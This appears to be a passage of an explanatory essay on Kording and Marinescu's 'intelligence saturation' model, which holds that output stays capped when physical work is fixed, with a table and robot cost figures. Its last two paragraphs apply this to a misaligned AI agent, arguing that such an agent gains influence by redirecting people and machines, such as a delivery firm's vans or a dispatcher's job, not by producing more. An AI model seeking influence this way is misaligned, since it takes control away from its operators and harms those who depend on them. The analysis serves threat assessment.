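Whether digital action matters most depends partly on how much anyone can achieve by thinking better while their physical means stay the same. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, argue that the gains run out. A baseball batter with unlimited intelligence would still miss the balls that are out of reach. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn this into a model of the economy in which all production combines physical work, P, with intelligence work, I, which people or machines can do remotely:

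output = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of physical work, and ρ sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When it is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, so more of one does little good without more of the other. Kording and Marinescu assume an elasticity of 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67.

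The table shows what happens if physical work stays at 1 while intelligence work grows. It weights the two equally, only as an illustration, and also includes an elasticity of 2 for comparison.

| Intelligence work | Output, elasticity 0.6 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | Unlimited |

With the lower elasticity, 0.6, even unlimited thinking less than triples output, while with the higher one output has no ceiling. The result depends almost entirely on the elasticity, which Kording and Marinescu acknowledge nobody has measured directly. They took the 0.6 from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with equipment.

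Some of their readers think AI might speed up physical work too. One commenter on Kording's *Intelligence saturation*, a shorter version of the argument, suggests, as Cotra does, that robots may be held back mainly by poor control, in which case smarter AI would speed up physical work almost as much as mental work. A reader of *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, the pair's article for the newsletter Transformer, adds that AI systems could design better robots and better factories to make them.

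Better control makes existing robots much more useful but doesn't increase their number. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), another economic model, assumes AI can operate every kind of machine and still treats the machines and the instructions as complements. Kording and Marinescu also stress how slowly physical things get cheaper. The average inflation-adjusted price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years. They say the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months, and at that rate a fivefold fall takes about 14 months. In *Transformer*, they mention that manufacturing-plant construction projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete.

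The argument has a more serious problem when applied to a misaligned agent, because influence isn't the same as output. The model describes how much an economy can make, so the ceiling in the table doesn't limit influence. An agent that altered a delivery company's schedule couldn't make its hundred vans carry more parcels, but it could send them all somewhere else. Redirecting what people and machines already do requires no new equipment, and a great many of them act on data every day.

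The argument does show where additional influence would be most valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's point that when one step in a chain of work becomes more reliable or cheaper, the remaining steps become more valuable. If programming skill becomes abundant, people or systems that will act on the results become the scarce resource. In the example with the lower elasticity, doubling physical work in an economy with ten units of intelligence work would raise output from 2.1 to 3.6, more than any increase in intelligence work could. An agent that already programs very well may likewise gain more influence from a dispatcher's job than from becoming a better programmer.
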